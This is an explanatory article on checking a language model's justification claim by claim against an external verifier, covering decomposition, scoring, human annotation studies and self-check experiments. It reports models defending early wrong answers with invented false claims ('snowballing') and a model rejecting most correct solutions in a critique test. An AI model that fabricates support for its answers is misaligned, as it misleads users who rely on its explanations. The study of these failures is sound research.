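# Checking a Model's Justification Claim by Claim Against an External Verifier

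## How a justification is split into claims and checked

When a large language model answers a question, it usually gives reasons and factual statements to support its answer. This *justification* tends to mix true and false statements, and claim-by-claim checking is a way to find the false ones. A program splits the justification into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader could judge true or false in isolation. A *verifier* outside the *subject model* (the model that wrote the text) then judges each claim. The verifier may be a stronger model, a model that reads search results, or a person.

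Suppose a user asks whether anyone has won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. The model answers yes, and explains that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband and Becquerel and won the 1911 chemistry prize for discovering radium and uranium. All of this is correct except the last word, which should be "polonium".

If a verifier must return one verdict on the whole sentence, neither option is good. "False" is strictly correct, because a string of statements joined by "and" is true only if every one of them is. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) builds this rule into its method by treating each claim as equivalent to the conjunction of its sub-claims. But a verdict of "false" also rejects the correct birthplace, date and both prizes, and it doesn't show which part is wrong. A verdict of "true" accepts the error about uranium. Verifiers do make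 this lenient mistake. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a model accepting multi-part statements on evidence for only some of the parts. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, splits answers because an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative.

Model-written text often mixes supported and unsupported claims. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), whose method many later systems adapt, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of sentences combined supported pieces with unsupported ones. The wrong part can be small. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had a small model use documents to answer financial questions, eight times each. Erroneous tokens (words or pieces of words) made up 2.77% of the average answer, but for 94.7% of the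 questions at least one of the eight answers contained an error.

### From sentence to claims

Splitting the text is called *decomposition*. The Curie sentence yields seven claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
4. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
5. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
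6. Marie Curie received the 1911 prize for discovering radium.
7. Marie Curie received the 1911 prize for discovering uranium.

A language model normally extracts the claims, one sentence at a time, and may correct errors in the text as it does so. If it changes the element in claim 7 to polonium, the verifier receives seven true claims and the error is lost from the record. *FactReasoner* (2025) therefore includes a warning in its extraction prompt that the paragraph may contain false information and must not be changed, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its extractor copy claims verbatim. An extractor can also add facts from its training that are not in the text. *FIZZ* (2024) uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, to discard any claim that does not follow from the original.

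An extractor can also omit content that should be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". An extractor that returns "the flag is iconic" and "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" keeps the one part nobody can verify and loses both numbers. Metropolitansky and Larson require extracted claims to be true whenever the source text is true, and to cover its verifiable content while leaving out the rest.

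Some sentences cannot be split cleanly into claims. The annotation guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) treat "If X, Y" as one claim because neither half is a claim without the other. Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's plastic bag ban could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". Researchers still disagree about how small the pieces should be.

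Each claim must also make sense on its own. In the list above, "her husband" has already become Pierre Curie, and "the 1911 chemistry prize" has become a Nobel Prize. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defined this task as rewriting a sentence so that it can be understood out of context while keeping its meaning. Replacing pronouns is often not enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim can look true on its own, but the text it came from was about a Swedish footballer of that name. A verifier needs the word "footballer" to avoid crediting her with someone else's medal.

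Adding too much context to a claim also causes errors. Suppose the rewriter turns claim 1 into "Marie Curie, who discovered radium and uranium, was born in Warsaw". The claim is now false, so the verifier marks a correct statement about her birthplace as wrong, which is a *false alarm*. Gunjal and Durrett propose adding only what identifies the subject and preferring the rewording that the most documents would support. In a synthetic test of two existing rewriting prompts, they estimated that an average of about 6% of claims had gained extra detail that could cause an error to be attributed to the wrong claim.

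Metropolitansky and Larson propose a more practical standard, under which missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", drawn from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The missing context is easy to overlook because the claim makes sense by itself, but a verifier could find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. Their extractor, Claimify, sets a sentence aside when the surrounding text doesn't make its meaning clear, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences in their tests.

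Some statements don't belong on the list of claims. If the model had added that Curie remains an inspiration to every young scientist, no source could confirm or refute it. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) sorts statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions or commands, and others such as "as a language model, I cannot", and it checks only the factual claims. This removed only 17 of 678 statements from its fact-heavy material, but a filter can remove far more from other kinds of text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from fiction. It keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the modifiers needed to identify it, and leaves out advice, stories and subjective opinion. Without such a filter, the line about young scientists would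 become an eighth claim and lower the justification's score because no source would support it.

### Evidence, verdicts and the way back to the words

The verifier next needs a *knowledge source* to check the claim against, such as Wikipedia or web search results. Song and colleagues search Google for the claim itself and keep up to ten results. Wang and colleagues have a model write search queries for the claim, then keep the five most relevant passages.

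Wang and colleagues also label each passage before judging the claim. A passage may support the claim, support part of it, refute it or be irrelevant. If the claim is that Elon Musk is founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, a passage that calls him CEO gives partial support, which is also a sign that the claim needed further splitting. They then use all the passages together to judge the claim "true", "false" or "not enough evidence". They say it is an open question how to combine reliable-looking passages that disagree. In practice, their annotators weigh the sources and search again.

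Claim 7 shows why the verdict takes some reasoning even in an easy case. A page about the 1911 prize would list radium and polonium without saying that uranium was not included, so the verifier has to infer that the page lists everything the prize was for. Min and colleagues had the same problem with a film credit. The actress Julia Faye's Wikipedia page did not mention *Cleopatra*, and the film's page did not mention her, so the evidence against the credit was its absence from both pages.

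Finally, the program has to link the verdict to the words it concerns in the model's answer. This is difficult because claim 7 was rewritten to be self-contained, and the model never wrote the exact sentence "Marie Curie received the 1911 prize for discovering uranium." *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes three ways to do it. The program can search for the claim's exact wording if the extractor copied it, ask a model which words gave rise to the false claim, or have the answer corrected and mark the words that the correction deletes or replaces. In the Curie sentence, the correction replaces one word, so the program marks only "uranium".

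Other designs avoid the problem by working directly on the original text. *MUCH* (2025) defines each claim by its character positions. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, don't use claims and instead have a stronger model with web search label names, dates and citations in the text. The labeled phrase can still be longer than the error. They note that in "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore look for the smallest faulty part, so in a claim that revenue fell by 11.4%, they label only the figure. According to *Enoki* (2026), human annotators often mark a whole phrase that contains the mistake, which can make a system that finds the exact words look worse than it is.

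### The score and its assumptions

With a verdict on every claim, the usual summary is *factual precision*, the share of claims that the knowledge source supports. Min and colleagues write it as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $y$ is the response, $A_y$ the list of its atomic claims and $C$ the knowledge source. The bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. For the Curie sentence the result is 6/7, or 86%. A strict verdict on the whole sentence would have scored it 0, the same as a sentence with seven errors. To score a model, Min and colleagues average $f(y)$ over many prompts and skip those it declined to answer.

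The formula rests on three assumptions, all of which can fail. One is that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim. Claim 1 meets this assumption, but "Marie Curie was born in Poland" is disputable because Warsaw, her birthplace, then belonged to the Russian Empire. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting it because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. This is one reason Min and colleagues chose them to measure the factual precision of language models, with human annotators judging whether each claim was supported.

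The standard formula also gives every claim the same weight. The user asked about prizes in two sciences, so claims 3, 4 and 5 support the answer, while the year of her birth is irrelevant to it. If the model had got the 1911 prize wrong instead of the element, the score could still have been 86%, even though the answer would have been left unsupported. Wang and colleagues label claims by importance, but the standard formula does not use these labels.

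The last assumption is that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia sometimes does. Min and colleagues found a film producer's page whose table listed one directing award for a film, while its text mentioned several.

"Supported" is deliberately a narrower term than "true". Min and colleagues argue that a claim's standing should depend on a source that its readers trust, because sources conflict and no verifier has direct access to the truth. The score therefore reflects the source's gaps and mistakes. For example, a short encyclopaedia entry that left out Becquerel would make claim 4 unsupported even though it is true, and an entry that repeated the uranium mistake would make claim 7 supported.

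The score depends heavily on how a method treats claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In a human check of 320 claims against search results, Song and colleagues found that the results contradicted only 9 and left 135 unsettled. They count both groups as unsupported. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a verifier with a "Not known" label and leaves unsettled claims out of the score. Suppose the only page retrieved for claim 7 doesn't mention what the 1911 prize was for, while other pages confirm the remaining six claims. Counting claim 7 as unsupported gives 6/7. Leaving it out gives 6/6, a perfect score for a sentence that contains a mistake. Two published percentages may therefore differ only because unsettled claims were scored differently.

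Precision also doesn't account for what a response leaves out. A model that wrote only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%. Min and colleagues give a more realistic example, a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring such omissions requires *recall*, the share of the claims a response should contain that it does contain. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide what the response should contain. Song and colleagues approximate it roughly by taking the median number of claims, K, across all models' responses in a subject area, and dividing the number of supported claims in a response by K, with a ceiling of 1. They then combine recall and precision in a harmonic mean. If K were 10, a response with six supported claims out of seven would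 have recall of 0.6 and a combined score of about 0.71. This recall measure rises with each supported claim up to K, whether or not the question called for that claim.

### Claims and the inference that joins them

Claim-by-claim checking does not test whether the claims support the conclusion. In the Curie example, changing "uranium" to "polonium" makes all seven claims true. If the model then concludes that Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two sciences, the conclusion is correct, but the seven claims do not establish it because none of them is about anyone else.

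In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) check facts and inferences separately. They had annotators label each step of a model's reasoning as bringing in outside knowledge, inferring something from earlier steps, or both. Knowledge steps were checked against Wikipedia. For inference steps, annotators assumed that every stated fact was correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed. In one example, a model gives Texas 39.53 million inhabitants and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference is valid even though the figure for Texas is wrong. In the main part of their dataset, 1,250 of 3,360 steps were inferences, which a search engine can do little to check.

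Sometimes a text implies an inference without stating it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, shuffled the events in summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In their example, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him. The retelling moves his violence to after her outing with another man, so it reads as a reaction to something she did, although each event still occurred. On a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100, the method of Min and colleagues scored 50.5. The same model scored 64.2 when it read each text whole, which is also poor, but splitting the texts had removed information the verifier needed. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that a set of facts can also mislead when its caveats and counterevidence are left out.

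Even when every claim passes, the reasoning that connects them may be wrong. This hardly matters for the Curie sentence, because the step from "physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911" to "two sciences" is trivial, but a medical or legal argument may go wrong at such a step. Some of these connections are also hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, which they think can't be split without losing the context that gives it meaning.

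### What does the checking

The easiest outside check to run is a *closed-book check*, in which a stronger model is given the claim and the question "True or False?" but no evidence. It works if the stronger model happens to have learned the relevant fact in training. Most large models would presumably catch the uranium error, but they have learned far less about obscure people, and they tend to label claims true. Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check claims from biographies generated by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Without evidence, ChatGPT's estimate of factual precision was 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%. A closed-book check by the subject model itself is a *self-check*, so the same gaps in its knowledge affect both the justification and the check.

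Retrieval from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia bases the verdict on text that anyone can inspect. Open web search covers more material, but its sources vary in quality. Some verifiers fit more than one category. The verifier prompt in *OpenFactCheck* (2024) instructs the model to use both the evidence and its own knowledge, which may raise accuracy but makes it unclear whether a positive verdict means that a source supports the claim or that the model remembers it. An experiment can also give the verifier more information than a working system would have. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the verifier receives the reference answer as well as the retrieved passages, and its labels set the threshold for a filter that later runs without such labels. A verifier used this way serves as an *oracle*, meaning that the experiment treats its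 verdicts as correct even though they may be wrong.

Human annotators supply the *gold labels*, the verdicts against which researchers judge all other verifiers. Annotation is slow even with software built for the job, taking Wang and colleagues 15 to 30 minutes per document. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each short biography annotated.

### Origins

All the parts existed before 2023. Min and colleagues liken their atomic facts to summary content units, the small units of content that Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. The checking comes from automated fact-checking, which researchers had worked on since the early 2010s. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes two landmarks in that field, ClaimBuster and FEVER. ClaimBuster was a pipeline that monitored documents, found claims in them and matched or checked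 each one. FEVER was a shared task in which systems had to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supported or refuted a claim written by a person. The newer work first had to produce the claims from long machine-written text, whereas FEVER supplied them, usually one at a time.

*Factored cognition*, an idea from AI safety, means breaking a hard task into pieces small enough to do and check separately. Elicit, which builds research tools on language models, presents claim-by-claim checking of summaries as an application of this idea in *Factored Verification*. A single claim is easier for both models and people to check than a whole summary, and Elicit hopes that weaker or less trusted models could supervise stronger ones this way.

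## What human fact-checkers find, claim by claim

Researchers judge automatic verifiers against human verdicts, so it matters what human checkers find and how much they agree with each other. This section starts with the 2023 biography study by Min and colleagues. Its three models and their error rates are long out of date, but the difficulties its annotators ran into remain.

### The 2023 biography study

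Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. Obscure people therefore count as much as famous ones in the averages, and the sample is probably more obscure than the mix of people users ask about. The researchers gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one.

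One group of annotators corrected lists of claims that InstructGPT had drafted. They split draft claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A second group, freelancers who named fact-checking as their expertise, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. All annotators first took a two-hour qualification test.

| Model | Claims per biography | Factual precision, where the model answered | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Model declined to answer | Agreement between two annotators |
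|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 88% |

PerplexityAI's 71.5% is low for a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. The "irrelevant" label partly explains this. Only supported claims raise the score, so an irrelevant claim lowers it as much as a false one, and PerplexityAI produced more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones. Based on the published shares, excluding irrelevant claims would raise PerplexityAI's precision to about 85%, ChatGPT's to about 65% and InstructGPT's to about 49%.

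Some claims were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier error. One biography credited Ylona Garcia with appearing in a television series. The annotators found no support for this, so they marked the next claim, that the series is a TV show, as irrelevant. Other claims were irrelevant because they were about the wrong person. A model asked about John Estes described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant sentences that didn't stem from an earlier error, compared with roughly 1% for the other two models. Min and colleagues attribute this to PerplexityAI's tendency to copy search results whether or not they fitted the prompt.

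Errors were spread across many sentences, but they were far more common in biographies of obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half over the same range, even though it uses a search engine.

Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography for all three models. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to further ones. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a test made up of short answers would miss many of the errors in a long justification.

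PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help locate errors.

### What "not supported" covers

To find out why PerplexityAI had scored so low, Min and colleagues reviewed 30 randomly chosen "not supported" claims from its output. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Ten of these differed from Wikipedia in a word, number or name. For example, PerplexityAI's output listed Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Recognizing the other three contradictions took some interpretation, as when a list of "successful films" included a commercial failure.

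For another seven claims, the annotators had to read a whole page and judge the claim by what the page didn't mention. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. His page mentions no donations, though he may have made some.

Five claims were subjective, often because PerplexityAI had copied an opinion from Wikipedia. For example, it repeated a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact. One claim was irrelevant to its subject, and one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia. The last three were annotators' mistakes. One of these involved the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, which is supported by Wikipedia's page about *Românul* but not by his own.

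A reader who took "not supported" to mean "false" would therefore have been right about roughly 20 of the 30 claims, though seven of those 20 were counted as false because Wikipedia doesn't mention what they assert. The sample is small and comes from one model that copied a lot. A model writing from memory would presumably copy fewer opinions and invent more facts.

Min and colleagues also checked whether claims that Wikipedia doesn't support have support elsewhere. They searched the whole web for 30 such ChatGPT claims about obscure people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists. They conclude that Wikipedia covers most of what matters in biographies. That seems fair as a rough judgement, but three out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, and failing to find support for the other 27 doesn't prove them false.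 Labels of this kind can show where and how often a text departs from its source, but not whether a claim that the source omits is true.

Two annotators labelled the same claims for 10% of the data, which is where the agreement figures in the table come from. Raw agreement can flatter a study in which one label dominates, because two people who mostly choose "supported" will often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

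$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Estimating $p_e$ from the label shares in the table gives rough kappas of 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. These are high for a task of this kind.

About 70% of the annotators' disagreements involved claims that are open to debate. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title because people widely credit him with the metal detector, but according to the evidence, Alexander Graham Bell had invented one some forty years before Fischer's patent. Annotators can therefore disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Fischer is an inventor. Another 21% of the disagreements were plain mistakes. More careful annotators would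 avoid those, but they would still disagree about debatable claims like the one about Fischer.

### Expert labels for harder reasoning

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that usually take an expert to see, whereas anyone with patience can look up a biographical fact. Recchia and colleagues built it for research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways that people or weaker models could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Experiments in that field mostly measure whether a judge reaches the right verdict on an answer. *FindTheFlaws* records what is wrong with a bad answer so that researchers can also test whether the judge rejected it for the right reason.

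| Dataset | Material | Size | Source of the errors | Marked errors the best model identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 planted them and the researchers revised them | 75% |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | 319 questions | GPT-4's own mistakes, on questions chosen because it did badly | 66% |
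| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | 72% to 82%, depending on the field |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced biology, chemistry and physics | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts made most of them subtler | 65% |
| Python650 | Competition programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 planted bugs and wrote faulty explanations of the code | 61%, for the explanations |

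Because the errors were planted, argued for or selected, the proportion of flawed solutions can't be used to estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The collection is useful for its labels and as evidence of how hard those labels are to produce.

CELS comes closest to claim-by-claim checking. At least two specialists read every sentence and marked any that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading. A sentence counted as flawed if two objected, correct if nobody did, and ambiguous if only one did. Of 4,843 sentences, 890 (18%) were ambiguous. Kappa was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and about 0.52 for law, all below the rough estimates for biographies. Recchia and colleagues exclude the ambiguous sentences when they test models. This makes the gold labels more reliable, but the test covers only sentences on which experts agree, and those are probably easier for models too.

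The medical questions were harder still. Clinicians with internet access spent a median of 29 minutes on each MedQA question, and two clinicians chose the same answer only 61% of the time. Individually, they agreed with the official answer key on 51% to 59% of questions. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set these aside as unreliable.

They also changed the instructions partway through to tell the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set of questions. The one clinician who worked on every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians, who split the questions among themselves, showed no such change. Expert labels can evidently depend on what the expert has heard about the model, at least on questions this hard.

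A correct conclusion was weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. In Python650, annotators found problems in 323 of 648 GPT-4 explanations that gave the right verdict on whether a program worked. Some of the prompts had hinted at the verdict, so the figure may not apply to explanations written without a hint.

Recchia and colleagues tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The models were much better at detecting flawed solutions than at identifying the errors in them. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% and identified the first error in 53%. It also rejected 62% of the correct solutions, so its high detection rate was due in large part to a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they were flawed. An experiment that recorded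 only rejections of flawed solutions would have greatly overstated its ability as a critic.

Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, which other human experts often disagree with too. For programming explanations that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the best model identified the same problem as the annotator in 24% of cases, and a second annotator did so in 26%. On the medical questions, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the reference clinician's criticism 66% of the time, compared with 34% for another clinician. Lojban was the clear exception, with 87% for a human expert and 72% for the best model. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some noise to the comparisons between models.

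### Newer models and the evidence they cite

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The models watched videos with sound, answered questions about them, and cited the time segments that supported each statement in their reasoning. Four models each answered 20 questions, and the 80 responses averaged 25.6 claims each. Annotators judged whether the cited segments, taken together, fully supported each claim.

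On WorldSense, a set of questions about what can be seen and heard in videos, the cited segments supported 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims. On Video-MMMU, which calls for more reasoning about figures and graphs, they supported only 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, at 66% and 33%. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni ranged from 35% to 41% on WorldSense and from 15% to 23% on Video-MMMU. Wan and colleagues report 86% answer accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MMMU, so the model seems to have been much better at answering these questions than at pointing to the evidence. The accuracy figure must be based on more than the ten questions they annotated from that set.

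These percentages can't be compared with the biography scores, because a claim fails this test if the model cites the wrong ten seconds of video, even when the claim is true and the video shows it a minute later. The percentages measure how well the model cites its evidence, and they are imprecise because each set has only ten questions.

The annotators agreed 86.1% of the time on whether the cited segments supported a claim, but only 73.7% of the time on whether it was a checkable claim about the video. Wan and colleagues kept every claim that at least one annotator thought checkable. Requiring both to agree would have removed 216 of these claims. This choice affects every percentage that follows because it changes the denominator.

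Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, had people make a similar judgement about 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers to open-ended questions. They classed 2,484 as factual, 258 as opinions, 64 as instructions and the rest as "other". About one sentence in seven therefore had no factual claim to label.

### What the labels cost, and why the rates don't compare

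Min and colleagues paid human fact-checkers about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. At that rate, the 6,500 biographies they wanted to score would have cost $26,000, so they built an automatic estimator. Their fact-checkers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports a rate of $15 an hour for its annotators.

Newer models can draft the list of claims, but people still have to correct it. Wan and colleagues started from drafts by Gemini 3 Pro. Correcting them took an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence, and settling differences between annotators took another 48.2 seconds. That comes to about ten minutes for a response of average length, before anyone checks whether the claims are supported. Many answers are much longer. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench, a set of 400 long answers with human labels for both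 the claims and the verdicts. Its answers average about 31 sentences. At the same pace, preparing the claims for one such answer would take about 43 minutes.

Studies also differ in how finely they split the text. Min and colleagues averaged more than four claims per sentence, Wan and colleagues about 3.4, and Zhang and colleagues two per factual sentence. The number of claims affects the score even when every verdict is right. The Marie Curie sentence contains one mistake, about uranium. Splitting the sentence into seven claims gives a precision of 86%. If an annotator keeps her birthplace and birth year together and treats the shared physics prize as one claim, there are five claims and the precision is 80%.

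It is also unclear how far the biography results extend to other writing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) argues that the method Min and colleagues used to extract claims is specific to biographies and doesn't work elsewhere. Min and colleagues suggest news and scientific findings as other uses, but exclude text that is nuanced or open to debate. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that in long research reports written by AI systems, a claim rarely has one passage that supports it word for word, and the evidence is often spread across a document. An annotator then has to read far more than a biography page and decide what the passages imply together. The biography annotators disagreed most often on this kind of judgement.

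## Experiments in which models check their own claims

Min and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace their human annotators, using biography claims that people had already judged. They ran the same model on each claim twice, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia, so the difference between the two runs measures the effect of the passages.

### The same claims, with and without evidence

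ChatGPT was the verifier in both runs. In the second, its prompt included five passages from the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. When it judged claims from biographies it had written, without the passages, it was checking its own work, although each prompt was new and didn't include the claim's source.

| Source of the verdicts | Precision of InstructGPT's biographies | Precision of ChatGPT's biographies | Precision of PerplexityAI's biographies |
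|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

ChatGPT's self-check overestimated the precision of its own biographies by about 32 points. A coin toss missed by 8. The coin did well here only because the true figure happened to be near 50%, but the self-check also did worse than the coin at picking out individual errors. Min and colleagues measured this with an F1 score,

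$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{F + E}$$

where $F$ is the number of claims the verifier flags, $E$ the number that the annotators marked as unsupported, and $T$ the number in both groups. On ChatGPT's biographies, the self-check scored 25.4 out of 100, the coin 45.0, and ChatGPT with passages 80.2.

Out of 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies, about 42 were errors by the annotators' standard. The self-check flagged about 10 claims, and its F1 of 25.4 implies that 6 or 7 of those were real errors, so it caught roughly one error in six. When given the passages, the same model caught about three in four. These estimates are imprecise because the precision figures average over biographies, while F1 pools all the claims.

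The comparison slightly favours the run with passages, because the annotators also judged claims against Wikipedia and counted true claims as errors if Wikipedia omitted them. Min and colleagues' web search suggested that such claims were rare, so this can explain only a small part of the gap. The large share of obscure people in the sample probably explains more of it.

On PerplexityAI's biographies, the closed-book check looks accurate, with an estimate of 74.8% against the human 71.5%. But its F1 was 25.4, and a coin scored 25.7. The estimate came out close because wrong verdicts cancel. Every error that a verifier misses raises its estimate of precision, and every false alarm lowers it. With $M$ missed errors and $A$ false alarms among $N$ claims,

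$$\text{estimated precision} - \text{true precision} = \frac{M - A}{N}$$

Suppose that 28 of 100 claims are wrong and a verifier flags 25 claims at random. On average, it will catch 7 errors, miss 21 and raise 18 false alarms. Its estimate of precision, the share of claims that are correct, will be 75%, close to the true 72%, even though its flags are no better than chance.

A more elaborate verifier shows the same effect. Min and colleagues combined a small open model, which read the passages, with a second test that estimated how well each word of the claim fitted Wikipedia's text, and accepted a claim only if it passed both. On ChatGPT's biographies, the combination came within 0.4 points of the human precision figure, while ChatGPT with passages was 6.8 points too high. Yet ChatGPT judged individual claims better, with an F1 of 80.2 against 70.5. Its mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported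 claims, and it wrongly rejected too few supported ones to offset them. Someone ranking models might reasonably prefer the combination, but correcting a justification requires accurate verdicts on individual claims.

Retrieval also has limits. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when it had retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim, and in another 17% an irrelevant passage misled the model. ChatGPT rarely got a claim wrong when it was given only the right passage.

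### Mistakes that a model rejects when asked again

For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that led ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer wrongly and then defend the answer with a false claim. When they put that claim to the same model in a new session, the model often rejected it, which suggests that such mistakes don't simply reflect false beliefs.

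Each of the three tasks had 500 yes-or-no questions. One asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one named city to another, which was never possible. The third asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular university, and none had. Because every question in a task had the same correct answer, a model that answered incorrectly would have to support its answer with a false claim about a specific factorization, flight or senator.

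The models nearly always answered before explaining. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in 96% of cases and ChatGPT in 98%. Neither model can be expected to test a large number for primality, or trace a route through a dozen flights, in the single step that produces the first word. After a wrong "No" to a primality question, the most natural continuation is an explanation of why the number isn't prime. Zhang and colleagues call this *snowballing*, because an early mistake leads to later ones that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

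In one of the senator questions, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it gave Hale's alma mater as Bowdoin College. The contradiction is slightly weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4's first answer also described Hale as graduating from Bowdoin and later attending Pennsylvania's law school. The second question asked about his alma mater and didn't mention the law school.

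| Task | What the check requires | False claims ChatGPT rejected | False claims GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Division | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Flights | Reading the list in the prompt | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Senators | Recalling facts | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

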